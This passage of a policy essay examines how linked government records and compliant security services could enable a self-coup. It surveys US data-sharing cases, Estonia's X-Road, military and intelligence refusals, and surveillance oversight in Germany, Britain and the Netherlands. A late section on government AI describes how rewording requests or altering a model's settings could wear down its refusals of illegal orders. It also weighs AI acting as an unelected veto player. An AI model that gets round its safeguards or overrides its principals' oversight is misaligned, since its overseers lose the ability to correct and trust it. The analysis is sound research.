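| Benefits | Asked this month how a fall in pay would affect housing benefit | 60,000 |
| Travel | Took a train to the same inland town on two particular Saturdays | 3,000 |

Each of these facts is harmless, and each list is too long to investigate. If the three facts were unrelated, about 72 dockworkers would have asked about their benefits, and the expected number who had also made both trips would be only 0.02. So if nine people appear on all three lists, the overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. They may have an innocent connection, such as singing in the same choir, but nine people are few enough for one police officer to visit in an afternoon.

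Software can list every place where workers from different ports arrived on the same day and rank the places by how unlikely that was, so the official doesn't need to know about the town in advance. The search doesn't require intercepting messages, so encrypted phones would not have protected the nine. The same query could find officers from several bases who met to discuss refusing an order, unless they drove there and paid cash.

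### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

In the 1960s, American officials proposed a national data center that would combine the records of many agencies. The public objected, and Congress eventually passed the Privacy Act of 1974. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), quoting the aim of preventing "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen".

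The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. An agency that wants to use records in a new way must publish a notice at least 30 days beforehand and invite comments. Agencies may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as by protesting, unless a statute or the person allows it or the records fall within authorized law enforcement. In 1988 Congress required agencies to sign written agreements before matching records by computer, and stated that the new rules did not authorize a national data bank.

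The consent rule has about a dozen exceptions. The most flexible allows disclosure for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the record. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses, and government guidance from 1987 treats any "necessary and proper" use as compatible. Sooknanan rejected that reading because it would let the executive decide what the act forbids. Another exception lets an agency hand over records for law enforcement if the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies what is needed.

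Several gaps in the Privacy Act matter for a self-coup. Its 1988 rules on matching records between databases don't apply to background checks for security clearances, the kind of matching closest to loyalty screening. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents. People can win damages only if they prove that the agency broke the law intentionally or willfully and that they suffered actual harm. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that mental distress doesn't count as actual harm.

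The consent rule doesn't apply when an agency buys data, because a company that sells its customers' records is not a federal agency. The act can apply after the agency files the data under people's names, but by then the agency has it. Agencies have also maintained that they don't need a warrant for phone locations that anyone can buy. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that such data could identify everyone who attended a protest. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

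### The American consolidation since 2025

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which calls for "eliminating information silos". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), the order directs agencies to give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. It also requires data from every state program that receives federal money. An executive order cannot repeal the Privacy Act. Congress' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill to write the order into statute, went to a House committee that December.

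**Personnel and Social Security records.** The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team then led by Elon Musk, began accessing agency systems in January 2025. The Office of Personnel Management gave about 20 DOGE members broad access to records on federal employees, retirees and job applicants. In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that this broke the Privacy Act's rules on disclosure and security. She found no support in the record for the claim that the access was prompted by a plan to modernize the systems. Trujillo (2026) reports the ruling in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which worked on the case against the government.

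The DOGE team did better in court at the Social Security Administration, where the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on its access in June 2025 while the case continued. Judge Ellen Hollander had imposed the restrictions, calling the team's work "a fishing expedition", and an appeals court had declined by nine votes to six to suspend her order, according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Wins at Supreme Court; Conservative Majority Ends Limits on Data Access*.

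**Tax records.** Tax law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give a taxpayer's address to investigators in a non-tax criminal case if their request already includes the person's name and an address. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to use this provision to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked about some 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned information on about 47,000. A judge found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times, including by answering requests that gave random numbers as the ZIP code, according to *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful* (2026). In 2026 an appeals court rejected a challenge to the agreement itself because the statute authorizes some sharing, but that September, in a separate case, a unanimous panel of the same court upheld a block on the IRS's policy for carrying out the agreement (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals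 Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*; Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

**Citizenship checks.** The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a system called SAVE, which used to check the immigration status of one person at a time, usually by immigration number. It could not look up most people born in the United States. In May 2025, after Trump ordered agencies to help states check voters' citizenship, DHS connected it to Social Security's master file and allowed bulk searches.

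Sooknanan's opinion describes how SAVE checks voters' citizenship. A state official uploads a spreadsheet with voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE sends these to Social Security, which reports whether each field matches its records, what citizenship code it has on file, and whether the person has died. If the state supplied only the last four digits, Social Security sends DHS the full number. If the result suggests that the person is not a citizen and there is an immigration number, SAVE automatically searches other federal systems.

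The main weakness is outdated data. Social Security may not learn that an immigrant has become a citizen until that person requests a new card or claims a benefit. DHS staff warned in internal documents in 2025 that these gaps could cause false results and that the new system did not comply with the Privacy Act. DHS published the required notice five months after the launch. Sooknanan struck down the new system in June 2026, but the Supreme Court let it resume on September 25 by a vote of six to three, according to *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026) in Democracy Docket, an outlet critical of the administration.

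ICE gave the software company Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform for managing deportations, according to Biometric Update's *Digital authoritarianism increasing as AI-enhanced surveillance reshapes federal policies under Trump*. Palantir has denied building a master database of Americans. Companies like Palantir usually supply the software that joins and displays records, while the agency keeps the data and decides who may see it. An agency that hires contractors needs less help from its own technical staff, who might object.

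| Matter | Latest major ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE and personnel records | Unlawful (October 2026) | Access withdrawn, remedy undecided |
| DOGE and Social Security records | Supreme Court allowed access (June 2025) | Judge still examining whether the team broke her earlier orders |
| Tax addresses for ICE | Block upheld (September 2026) | Sharing policy blocked while the case continues |
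| Expanded SAVE | Unlawful (June 2026), then ruling suspended (September 2026) | In use during the appeal |

The personnel case shows how hard it is to undo a disclosure. The government says no further relief is needed, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs still want the DOGE team's copies deleted. A court can order the deletion, but it would have trouble confirming that nobody kept a copy.

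### The government's case, and the evidence of misuse

The government has good reasons to link some records. Congress's auditors estimated that federal agencies made $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024, many of which better checks could have caught. In a five-month trial, the Treasury used Social Security's full death records to prevent or recover $31 million in payments. Congress had authorized that access for a limited period, which suggests that fighting fraud doesn't require giving officials access to every record.

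The administration also argues that it needs the data to enforce immigration and election law. DHS (2026) contends that existing statutes authorize SAVE. After Sooknanan's ruling, DHS's general counsel, James Percival, accused the left of fighting to stop the government from solving problems "they insist do not exist" (Swenson and Hussein, 2026, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*). Noncitizens do sometimes register to vote. When Texas checked 18 million voters, SAVE flagged 2,724 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 6,600 (The Washington Times, 2025).

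Some of those flags were wrong. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a quarter of the flagged voters in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship, and Sooknanan found that some citizens elsewhere had lost their registrations. This harm is documented, but it does not prove that anyone intended to remove eligible voters.

The most serious disclosure for the argument about self-coups came from the Justice Department. In January 2026 it told Hollander's court that a DOGE member at Social Security, who had access to one of the country's most sensitive databases, had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. Emails suggested that the group wanted help matching Social Security data to voter rolls. The department said it had found no evidence that the group received any data, and it did not say that the president knew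 about the agreement. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the judge has refused to cancel an inquiry into whether the team violated her orders.

Other uses are so far only alleged or feared. Biometric Update mentions claims that the Environmental Protection Agency used AI to look for disloyalty in employees' messages, but the agency denies doing so. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order on information silos serves deportation more than efficiency. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the joined records to find protest organizers or to predict which officers would refuse an order.

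A flawed citizenship check could also give a president a pretext to reject an election defeat. At the Texas rate, a check of five million registered voters would flag about 760. That would matter only in an extremely close race, such as Florida's in 2000, when George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

### Linking without pooling in Estonia

Estonia's agencies keep their records in separate databases and, since 2001, have exchanged data through X-Road, software that connects those databases over the internet. If a benefits officer needs an applicant's address, the benefits agency's server sends a digitally signed request to the population register. The register's server checks that the agency has permission for that type of query and returns only the address. Both servers log the exchange, with cryptographic protection against later changes.

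Estonians can also use an online service called the data tracker to see which institutions have looked them up, and ask why. This discourages officials from looking up a neighbor or a former spouse. But the tracker covers only the databases that have joined it, and it leaves out secret inquiries by police or security services to avoid warning suspects. It would therefore be much less likely to reveal misuse by a security agency under a leader's control than by an ordinary official.

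Estonia's X-Road also makes linkage easy. Every resident has a personal code that appears across government databases, so there is little need for probabilistic matching. SAVE, like X-Road, works largely by sending queries between agencies' separate systems. The more important differences are that Estonia limits each agency to approved types of query and lets people see many of the results. SAVE accepts whole voter lists, and the people on them may learn of a search only when an election office writes to them.

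Those limits last only if someone outside the government defends them. In 2025 Estonia's parliament passed a law that would have let the country's Financial Intelligence Unit combine large amounts of personal data for analysis. President Alar Karis, who does not run the government, refused to sign it and sent it back to parliament.

### Whether separation still protects anyone

Even when one president commands every agency, keeping their databases separate means that more people have to cooperate with a search. Suppose a search needs records from five agencies, and someone with authority in each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five agencies comply is 33 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single pooled database. If the president first appoints loyal chiefs and reduces the chance of refusal to 2 percent, those figures become 90 and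 98 percent, and separation adds very little protection.

In early 2025 a senior US Treasury official left after resisting DOGE's access to the federal payment system. The acting head of Social Security left after a dispute over DOGE's access to records, and the acting head of the IRS resigned over an agreement to share data with ICE. The president found replacements, and the sharing went ahead. The departures still alerted the press and the people who later sued, which would have been less likely if one compliant manager had already controlled all the data in a single system.

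Courts have not settled how far the law treats agencies under one president as separate. The Privacy Act clearly treats them as separate, and Cote applied its limits on disclosure from one agency to another. But when a later order told DHS to compile lists of citizens for each state, the Supreme Court (2026) let it proceed in August, calling it "an internal directive from the President to his subordinates." JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) explains that the challengers had not shown a concrete enough injury before the November election. The court did not decide whether the lists are lawful. If people can sue only after the data has harmed them, a president could assemble a file for a self-coup before anyone could challenge it in court.

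Even successful lawsuits have been slow. Courts struck down the expanded SAVE after 13 months and ruled against the disclosure of personnel records after 21 months. Like the Canadian ruling on emergency powers, such decisions may deter a permanent database but come too late to help during a self-coup.

Keeping government databases separate offers more protection when the president cannot dismiss the people who hold the records. American states keep their own voter rolls, and many refused when the Justice Department demanded full copies. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed the department's suit to obtain California's rolls. But The Washington Times reported in 2025 that most Republican-led states had rushed to sign agreements to run their rolls through SAVE, a federal system for checking citizenship, so this protection depends partly on which party governs a person's state.

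## When security services refuse an unconstitutional order

Keeping databases apart slows a president down only if some of the people in charge of them refuse to cooperate. A self-coup also depends on soldiers, police officers and analysts who could refuse, and scholars disagree about which of them will. Some expect professional services to restrain a president because they have their own rules, careers and lawyers, and because their members swear loyalty to a constitution. But Sharan Grewal (2024) argues in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that weak, apolitical armies are the most likely to help a president carry out a self-coup, while powerful, politicized armies are the most likely to stage coups themselves.

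### Why an apolitical army might obey

Part of Grewal's explanation is the army's self-interest. A president can easily win over an army that earlier governments neglected. Tunisia's dictators had kept the army far from power, so even one ministry was a major gain. Before he suspended parliament in July 2021, Saied made a military doctor health minister, let the army lead the response to covid-19, and promoted top officers to ranks that few Tunisians had held.

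Officers also obey out of habit. Those who have learned to stay out of politics may feel that refusing their commander in chief would itself be political. One Tunisian general told Grewal, "To say 'no, this is unconstitutional' would have been intervention into the political arena." Grewal contrasts Tunisia with Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001 and Brazil in 2022, where armies with long histories of involvement in politics had fewer qualms about refusing.

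Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* presents Grewal's statistical evidence from 80 transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2010. Grewal measures an army's power by the share of the budget that the previous dictatorship spent on it. Elected leaders were about three times as likely to end a new democracy if it had inherited a marginalized army rather than an empowered one. But a new democracy had a 40 percent chance of falling to a coup within ten years if the dictatorship had spent more than 30 percent of its budget on the army, compared with under 10 percent for those with the most marginalized armies.

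A new democracy is usually still better off inheriting a weak army than a powerful one. A weak army lowers the risk of a coup by about 30 percentage points. If the ten-year risk of an executive takeover is *t* with a powerful army and 3*t* with a weak one, the weak army does more harm than good only when the extra takeover risk, 2*t*, exceeds those 30 points. That would require a takeover risk above 45 percent with a weak army. Grewal doesn't recommend giving armies more political power, and these figures are a good reason not to.

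The figures are also an indirect test of the theory, because they concern new democracies, and an elected leader can end a democracy without any help from soldiers. Grewal's *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups* addresses the question more directly, using a new cross-national dataset of what armies did during self-coups. Grewal describes a politicized army as an additional "veto player", someone whose consent the president needs.

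Even the Tunisian case is open to dispute. *A Paradox of Professionalism*, based on interviews with officers in 2021 and 2022, makes the same argument but adds that the army recruited from groups outside the elite, who sympathized with Saied. *Coup in Tunisia* (2022), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, suggests that the generals wanted a strong leader to protect the political influence and resources they had gained over the previous decade. If ambition mattered more than deference, teaching officers that they may refuse would have changed little unless they also stood to lose something by obeying.

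### Similar armies, different answers

An army powerful enough to block a self-coup may also support one. Peru's army had governed the country from 1968 to 1980, but it surrounded Congress with tanks for President Fujimori in 1992. Guatemala's army had also dominated politics for decades. When President Serrano tried to copy Fujimori a year later, the army went along at first and then abandoned him within about a week.

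Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military backing separates successful self-coups from failed ones. Among the cases they place in democracies, the army supported the president in Peru, Uruguay and Pakistan, where the self-coups succeeded. It withheld support in Guatemala, Indonesia, Ecuador, Gambia and the United States, where they failed. The exception is El Salvador, where President Bukele had the army's support but still backed down.

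An army may abandon a president because he is already losing, so this pattern doesn't show that the army's decision came first. In Ecuador in 2005, Congress had already voted to depose President Lucio Gutiérrez when the army withdrew its support and escorted him out of the palace. In Gambia, a military intervention by neighboring countries finally forced President Jammeh from office. Singh argues that officers in a coup back the side they expect others to back, which suggests they would act similarly in a self-coup.

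| Self-coup | Army's political history | Other reactions to the president's move | Army's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | Had governed until 1980 | Congress opposed it, but most of the public approved | Supported him |
| Guatemala, 1993 | Had dominated politics for decades | Constitutional Court declared it void; foreign governments cut aid | Supported him, then withdrew |
| Indonesia, 2001 | Held reserved seats in the legislature | Supreme Court and legislature rejected it | Refused |
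| Tunisia, 2021 | Marginalized | Crowds celebrated; the country had no constitutional court | Closed parliament |
| Brazil, 2022 | Had governed until 1985 | United States warned the generals against it | Two of three commanders refused |

In these five cases, the army's response tracks opposition from courts, the public or foreign governments more closely than it tracks the army's history. Five cases are too few to settle which matters more, and some of the opposition was possible only because the army didn't immediately suppress it. Commanders within one politicized military can also respond differently. In Brazil, the army and air force commanders refused, but the air force commander testified that the navy's commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered troops. The Supreme Court later convicted Garnier and three retired army generals who had been Bolsonaro's ministers.

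### The American military in 2020 and 2021

The United States is a hard case for Grewal's theory because its officers have a strong tradition of obeying civilians. On June 1, 2020, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined President Trump as he walked across Lafayette Square, near the White House, to a photo opportunity at a church. Police had just forced peaceful protesters out of the square. Milley later apologized publicly for taking part, in a speech he had not cleared with the White House. Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe the episode as a wake-up call that made senior officers watch for further attempts to use them politically.

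Trump considered invoking the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops for law enforcement, and the generals warned him of the political consequences. In November 2020, with the acting defense secretary present, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in a speech that soldiers "do not take an oath to a king or a queen." On January 12, 2021, the Joint Chiefs told all service members in a memorandum that disrupting the constitutional process was against the law and that Joe Biden would be inaugurated.

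But Trump never ordered the military to stop the count of electoral votes. Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that the closest he came was telling acting defense secretary Christopher Miller to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. The episode is therefore better evidence that officers can deter such an order than that they would have refused it. The warnings may have worked, or Trump may never have intended to give one.

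American officers usually defer to civilians on the principle that elected leaders have "a right to be wrong". Voters can punish a president's foolish decision at the next election, but Pion-Berlin and colleagues point out that he can do great damage before then. The principle is weakest in a self-coup, because a president who overturns an election removes the remedy that justified deferring to him. In an interview with War on the Rocks, Pion-Berlin and a co-author still hesitated to say anyone should explicitly encourage military dissent. Their caution is sensible, since an officer who wrongly believes a president threatens democracy could use the same reasoning to justify a coup.

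### Hoover and the Huston Plan

Milley also reportedly told colleagues, "You can't do this without the CIA and the FBI" (reprinted in National Review, 2021). The Huston Plan of 1970 is the best-documented case of an American intelligence chief blocking a president, but it is not very reassuring.

On June 5, 1970, President Nixon asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency for a report on how to collect more intelligence about antiwar and Black radicals. His aide Tom Charles Huston worked closely on it with William Sullivan, an FBI official who wanted to remove limits that J. Edgar Hoover had put on the bureau's methods. Huston then recommended the most aggressive options, including opening mail and breaking into homes. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the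 Rights of Americans* (1976), he told the White House that break-ins were "clearly illegal" and amounted to burglary, but were also the most fruitful tool. Nixon approved the options Huston had recommended.

All four agency heads had signed the report, but Hoover had added footnotes objecting to looser rules. When Huston's orders arrived, Hoover went straight to Attorney General John Mitchell, who had not heard of the plan. Mitchell advised Nixon against it, and the White House recalled the orders on July 27, four days after sending them.

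Hoover's motives were mostly self-protective. He had allowed break-ins and mail opening for years. *Spying on Americans* (Prados and Nichter, 2020) quotes Sullivan's recollection of him saying, "It is becoming more and more dangerous and we are apt to get caught." Hoover did not mind such methods if someone above him took responsibility, and he told Mitchell in writing that the FBI would carry out the plan on explicit instructions. He was past retirement age and needed his appointment renewed every year, so he could have lost his job over a scandal. He also wanted to protect the FBI's authority. He had recently cut formal ties with the CIA in a quarrel over a source, and he opposed the permanent committee that would have given other agencies a say in domestic intelligence.

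Much of the surveillance went on anyway. The report to Nixon said that secret mail opening had stopped, but the CIA continued it until 1973. The FBI lowered the minimum age for campus informants. The NSA kept adding Americans to its watch list and passing their international messages to other agencies. Nixon had asked the agencies to do more, but they were already doing things he apparently didn't know about, and they did not stop when he withdrew his approval. An agency that can resist a president may also use that independence to expand its own spying.

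Refusal is a weaker safeguard in intelligence agencies than in armies. A soldier sent to close a legislature can see the building and the people inside. An analyst may receive only a name and a plausible reason to look it up, and if an order is divided among ten analysts, it may not look improper to any of them. Refusals are also hard for outsiders to notice, so one refusal rarely encourages another. But an intelligence officer can matter a great deal. In Guatemala, the head of military intelligence, Otto Pérez Molina, helped turn the army against Serrano.

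### What makes refusal easier

The clearer it is that an order is illegal, the less an officer has to rely on his own political judgment. Guatemala's Constitutional Court ruled against Serrano within hours. In Tunisia, Saied cited an emergency article of the constitution that required parliament to stay in session. The constitutional court that could have ruled against him had never been formed, because politicians couldn't agree on its judges. Grewal proposes giving defense ministries independent legal offices and letting armies and parliaments refer doubtful orders to judges. A general could then wait for a ruling and say he is following the law, not opposing the president. This would help in a self-coup only if the judges ruled within hours.

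Lawyers could have made a difference in 1970 too. Nobody drafting the report for Nixon consulted the CIA's general counsel or Attorney General Mitchell, and Huston could not recall anyone at the meetings objecting that the methods were illegal. The plan lasted only days after Mitchell heard about it. But lawyers are a weak check if the president can dismiss them. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the commander in chief's orders.

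Allies also help officials refuse an order. Huston thought Hoover won largely because the attorney general supported him, and Mitchell warned that Hoover could ruin the White House by leaking the plan. A junior analyst has no powerful friend or famous name and so depends more on whistleblower protections. Those protections may do little good if the official who receives the complaint has been dismissed, as about 17 inspectors general were in 2025, or if the person who complains loses their job at once, as Hong Jang-won did in South Korea.

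Fear of exposure may lead people to refuse an order even when they have no principled objection to it. At the first drafting meeting in 1970, Colonel John Downie said the Army would stay out of domestic spying. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold hearings on the Army's earlier surveillance of civilians, and Downie later admitted that the Army would have resisted far less without that pressure. His admission is unusually good evidence because he had no reason to make the Army look less principled than it was.

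Crowds and foreign governments can also discourage security services from obeying. South Korean soldiers stalled in front of civilians who were filming them. According to Grewal, American pressure reportedly persuaded Brazil's generals not to back Bolsonaro, whereas the United States cut military aid to Tunisia only gradually and by half. Crowds and foreign governments cannot discourage obedience to an order that nobody outside the agency knows about.

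### What disappears when software does the work

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), considers what would happen if AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, replaced many American officials. Officials sometimes resist illegal orders because they have consciences, because a later government might prosecute them, or because the law protects employees who refuse to break it. They also leak information, and they work slowly enough that a judge may have time to stop an illegal program before it is finished. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to be obedient and discreet by default, and to work much faster.

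If 20 accomplices each have a 5 percent chance of refusing, as in the earlier example, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one refuses. Twenty copies of the same AI model would probably all respond the same way, so the president would face one decision instead of 20.

A much stricter model would not necessarily restore the protection. If it refuses 95 percent of the time and an aide rewords the request 20 times, the chance that it agrees at least once is also 64 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent, and a well-trained model might reject every version for the same reason. But an official who refused once would remember the request and might tell a journalist, while an aide can usually start a new session in which the model has no memory of the last one.

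Jack Goldsmith, a law professor quoted by Lawfare, calls the possibility of criminal charges against subordinates "a very powerful check" on the executive branch. If AI replaced many of those subordinates, prosecutors could still charge the officials who instruct it, but there would be fewer of them, and the president could choose them more carefully.

Some of the resistance lost when AI replaces staff protects nobody. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that voters elect a president to carry out policies, and that a bureaucracy can obstruct lawful policies as well as illegal ones. A self-coup also still needs soldiers or police, because a language model cannot block the door of a legislature. Resistance will disappear first from office work such as searching records, compiling dossiers and planning arrests. Refusal in those jobs was already less visible than in an army, and leaks probably did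 more than refusal to expose wrongdoing.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

If developers can train AI to obey a president, they can also train it to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that agents in government serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws for them, especially constitutional and criminal law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would avoid breaking the law only when getting caught would hurt the person they serve. Anyone wanting to use an agent for government work would first have to show that it follows the law. Programmers would not need to translate each statute into code, because current models can read laws and reason about them.

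An AI system that refuses illegal orders could do better than human officials in some cases. Officials may fear losing their pensions or wait for colleagues to refuse first, but the system's refusal doesn't depend on either. The Huston Plan would have been an easy test, because its author wrote that the break-ins were illegal. A model that refused to schedule them would have done better than the experienced, powerful officials who discussed the plan. By Huston's account, none of them objected on legal grounds.

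Saied's orders in Tunisia would have been much harder to recognize as unconstitutional, because he could cite an article of the constitution and there was no constitutional court to contradict him. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* warns that many alarming national security orders would be at least arguably legal, because prominent scholars or the president's own lawyers have defended the legal theories behind them. *Law-Following AI* would let an agent take some actions that may turn out to be illegal, since an agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be useless. A president planning a self-coup could exploit that latitude, because such a president will usually have a lawyer who can make the law look unclear.

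AI agents raise the same problem Grewal describes. An agent that accepts the president's reading of the constitution whenever it is arguable would behave like the Tunisian general. If the agent substitutes its own reading, it would be a new, unelected veto player, and whoever trained it would have considerable power over the government.

O'Keefe and colleagues raise the narrower possibility of designing government AI to comply automatically with court orders. Once a court had ruled, an AI agent would not have to interpret the constitution on its own. This would have helped in Guatemala, where the court acted quickly, but not in Tunisia. They also ask whether such systems could report abuses to Congress, which might replace some of the leaks that now come from human officials.

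Either design would have to work even when the president controls the agencies that use it. An agency with access to a model's internal settings could weaken its refusals much faster than a president could retrain thousands of colonels, and users might not notice the change. Testing before deployment would therefore not be enough, and someone outside the executive would have to keep checking that the agency was still running the version that passed.

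## Placing surveillance under courts, parliaments and several parties

Many democracies already let someone outside the executive check what their intelligence agencies do, and a few let that outsider stop an operation. The argument that AI surveillance favors the incumbent may not hold where such checks exist, but they vary in which powers they take from the executive and how easily the executive can regain them.

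### What each proposal takes from the executive

| What the executive gives up | Example | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sole power to start surveillance | A Dutch board must approve hacking and wiretaps | Use of records it already holds |
| Secrecy during and after an operation | American inspectors general read agencies' files | The chance to act before anyone looks |
| Sole choice of an agency's head | Croatia's president and prime minister must both sign the appointment | Command of the head once in office |
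| Running the system | After 2015, American phone companies held call records instead of the NSA | The power to request searches |

These remedies suit different abuses. Independent authorization requires a body outside the executive to approve surveillance before it starts. This rule could have covered the phone tracking that Yeo In-hyung requested on the night of martial law in South Korea. It would not have covered his command's file on generals, because reading personnel records does not require a phone tap. An inspector with access to every file might have found the one on generals, and South Korea has since promised to appoint such an inspector.

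Sharing the choice of a surveillance agency's head probably helps least, since the head still takes orders from the executive afterward. Moving the system itself outside the executive goes furthest, but it can be awkward to run. From 2015, phone companies kept Americans' call records, and the NSA needed a court's approval for each search. The NSA gave up the program in 2019, after the companies had sent it records it had no right to receive.

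### Germany's commission and council

Germany's G10 Commission must consent before the domestic, foreign or military intelligence service can monitor a particular person's communications. It is named after Article 10 of the constitution, which protects the privacy of mail and telecommunications. The Commission stands in for a court, because people who don't know they are under surveillance can't sue. Parliament's control panel, a small committee that oversees the services, appoints the Commission's members, who hold honorary posts.

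The German federal government's *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (2026) answers questions from the Left party about this surveillance. It gives no refusal figures, and the latest annual report it mentions covers 2023. The government also declined, even in classified form, to break the surveillance down by target, such as espionage or left-wing and right-wing extremism. It argued that targets could learn from the numbers where the services were looking. The control panel still receives this breakdown but stopped publishing it after its report for 2021. This is a loss, because outsiders could have used the breakdown to notice a sudden shift toward one political side.

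The Independent Control Council is more like a court. Parliament created it in 2021, after the Constitutional Court ruled that Article 10 also protects foreigners abroad. Its judges review the foreign intelligence service's bulk interception orders in advance and can stop any they find unlawful. Under amendments published by the Bundesregierung (2021), the government forwards the names of candidate judges to the control panel, which elects them by simple majority.

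On November 13, 2026, the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed a reform that transfers the Commission's work to the Council. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), 308 members voted for it, 190 voted against, and 71 abstained, and no opposition party supported it. The Constitutional Court had already criticized the Commission's design, according to an expert's statement to the Bundestag. The reform also lets the domestic intelligence service analyze data with AI and match faces against online images, as beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) reports.

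A single council can follow an operation from start to finish, which is hard for several bodies that each see part of it. But a hostile majority would have only one body to fill, and under the 2021 rule it could do so without opposition votes. Other checks are getting weaker. In heise online's *BfDI*, the outgoing data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called it "complete nonsense" to expand the services' powers while removing the services from her office's supervision. A court had already ruled that she could not sue the foreign service for access to its information, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*.

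The Council also hears mainly from the service that wants approval. Wetzling (2024), in *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*, proposes that the Council also hear from an advocate who would represent the people under surveillance and could challenge the service's account.

### Britain's double lock

Under Britain's "double lock", a minister usually issues the warrant for the most intrusive surveillance, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve it. The prime minister appoints the commissioners for three-year terms on the recommendation of the country's top judges and the justice minister. Dismissing a commissioner early normally requires a vote of both houses of Parliament.

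The commissioner reads the application and decides whether the minister had adequate grounds to find the surveillance necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the group, to reconsider, and a second refusal is final. To intercept a legislator's communications, the agency also needs the prime minister's approval. This protects legislators from an overzealous minister but not from a prime minister planning a self-coup.

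The double lock does not generally cover communications data, which shows who contacted whom and when. In a self-coup, this data could reveal which officers are sounding one another out. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, the office that supports the judges, records 345,567 authorizations for such data in 2024. Judges considered only 13 requests for it that year, all to identify journalists' sources. IPCO staff approve most of the rest. Requests on national security grounds, about 10,700 in 2024, can bypass the staff, though inspectors may look at them later.

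### The Dutch review board

The Dutch board, known by its initials as the TIB, has two members with long experience in the judiciary and one technical expert. The government appoints them for six years from candidates nominated by the lower house of parliament. A request goes through four steps:

1. The civilian or military intelligence service asks its minister for permission to use an intrusive power, such as hacking.
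2. If the minister agrees, the board checks that the plan is necessary, proportionate, well targeted and the least intrusive option, and that the paperwork is complete.
3. If the board finds the permission unlawful, the service can't go ahead, but it may submit a revised request.
4. A separate supervisor checks during and after the operation that the service keeps to the rules.

Most permissions last three months, after which the service has to apply again. In its annual report for 2025, the TIB says it reviewed nearly 100 requests a week and decided about 96 percent of them within a week.

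Having a technical expert on the Dutch board that reviews hacking requests makes it easier to avoid what happened in Poland, where judges approved surveillance without knowing that the agency would use Pegasus spyware. In 2025 the Dutch board rejected a hacking request from the military intelligence service because the service had left out technical risks that the board already knew about.

The board has also accommodated the services. When it expected to reject the renewal of an operation that had run for years, it suggested that the service apply under an older law instead, and then approved that application, because it thought an interruption could harm national security. That may have been sensible, but a government that wanted a compliant board could ask for the same flexibility.

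### Reading the refusal figures

| Requests | Considered | First refused | Blocked in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 | 4,615 | 206 (4.5%) | 60 (1.3%) |
| Britain, 2024, all types with refusal figures | About 7,200 | 13 (0.2%) | – |
| – Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 | – |
| – Targeted hacking | 3,036 | 8 | – |
| – Bulk interception, hacking and communications data | 80 | 0 | – |

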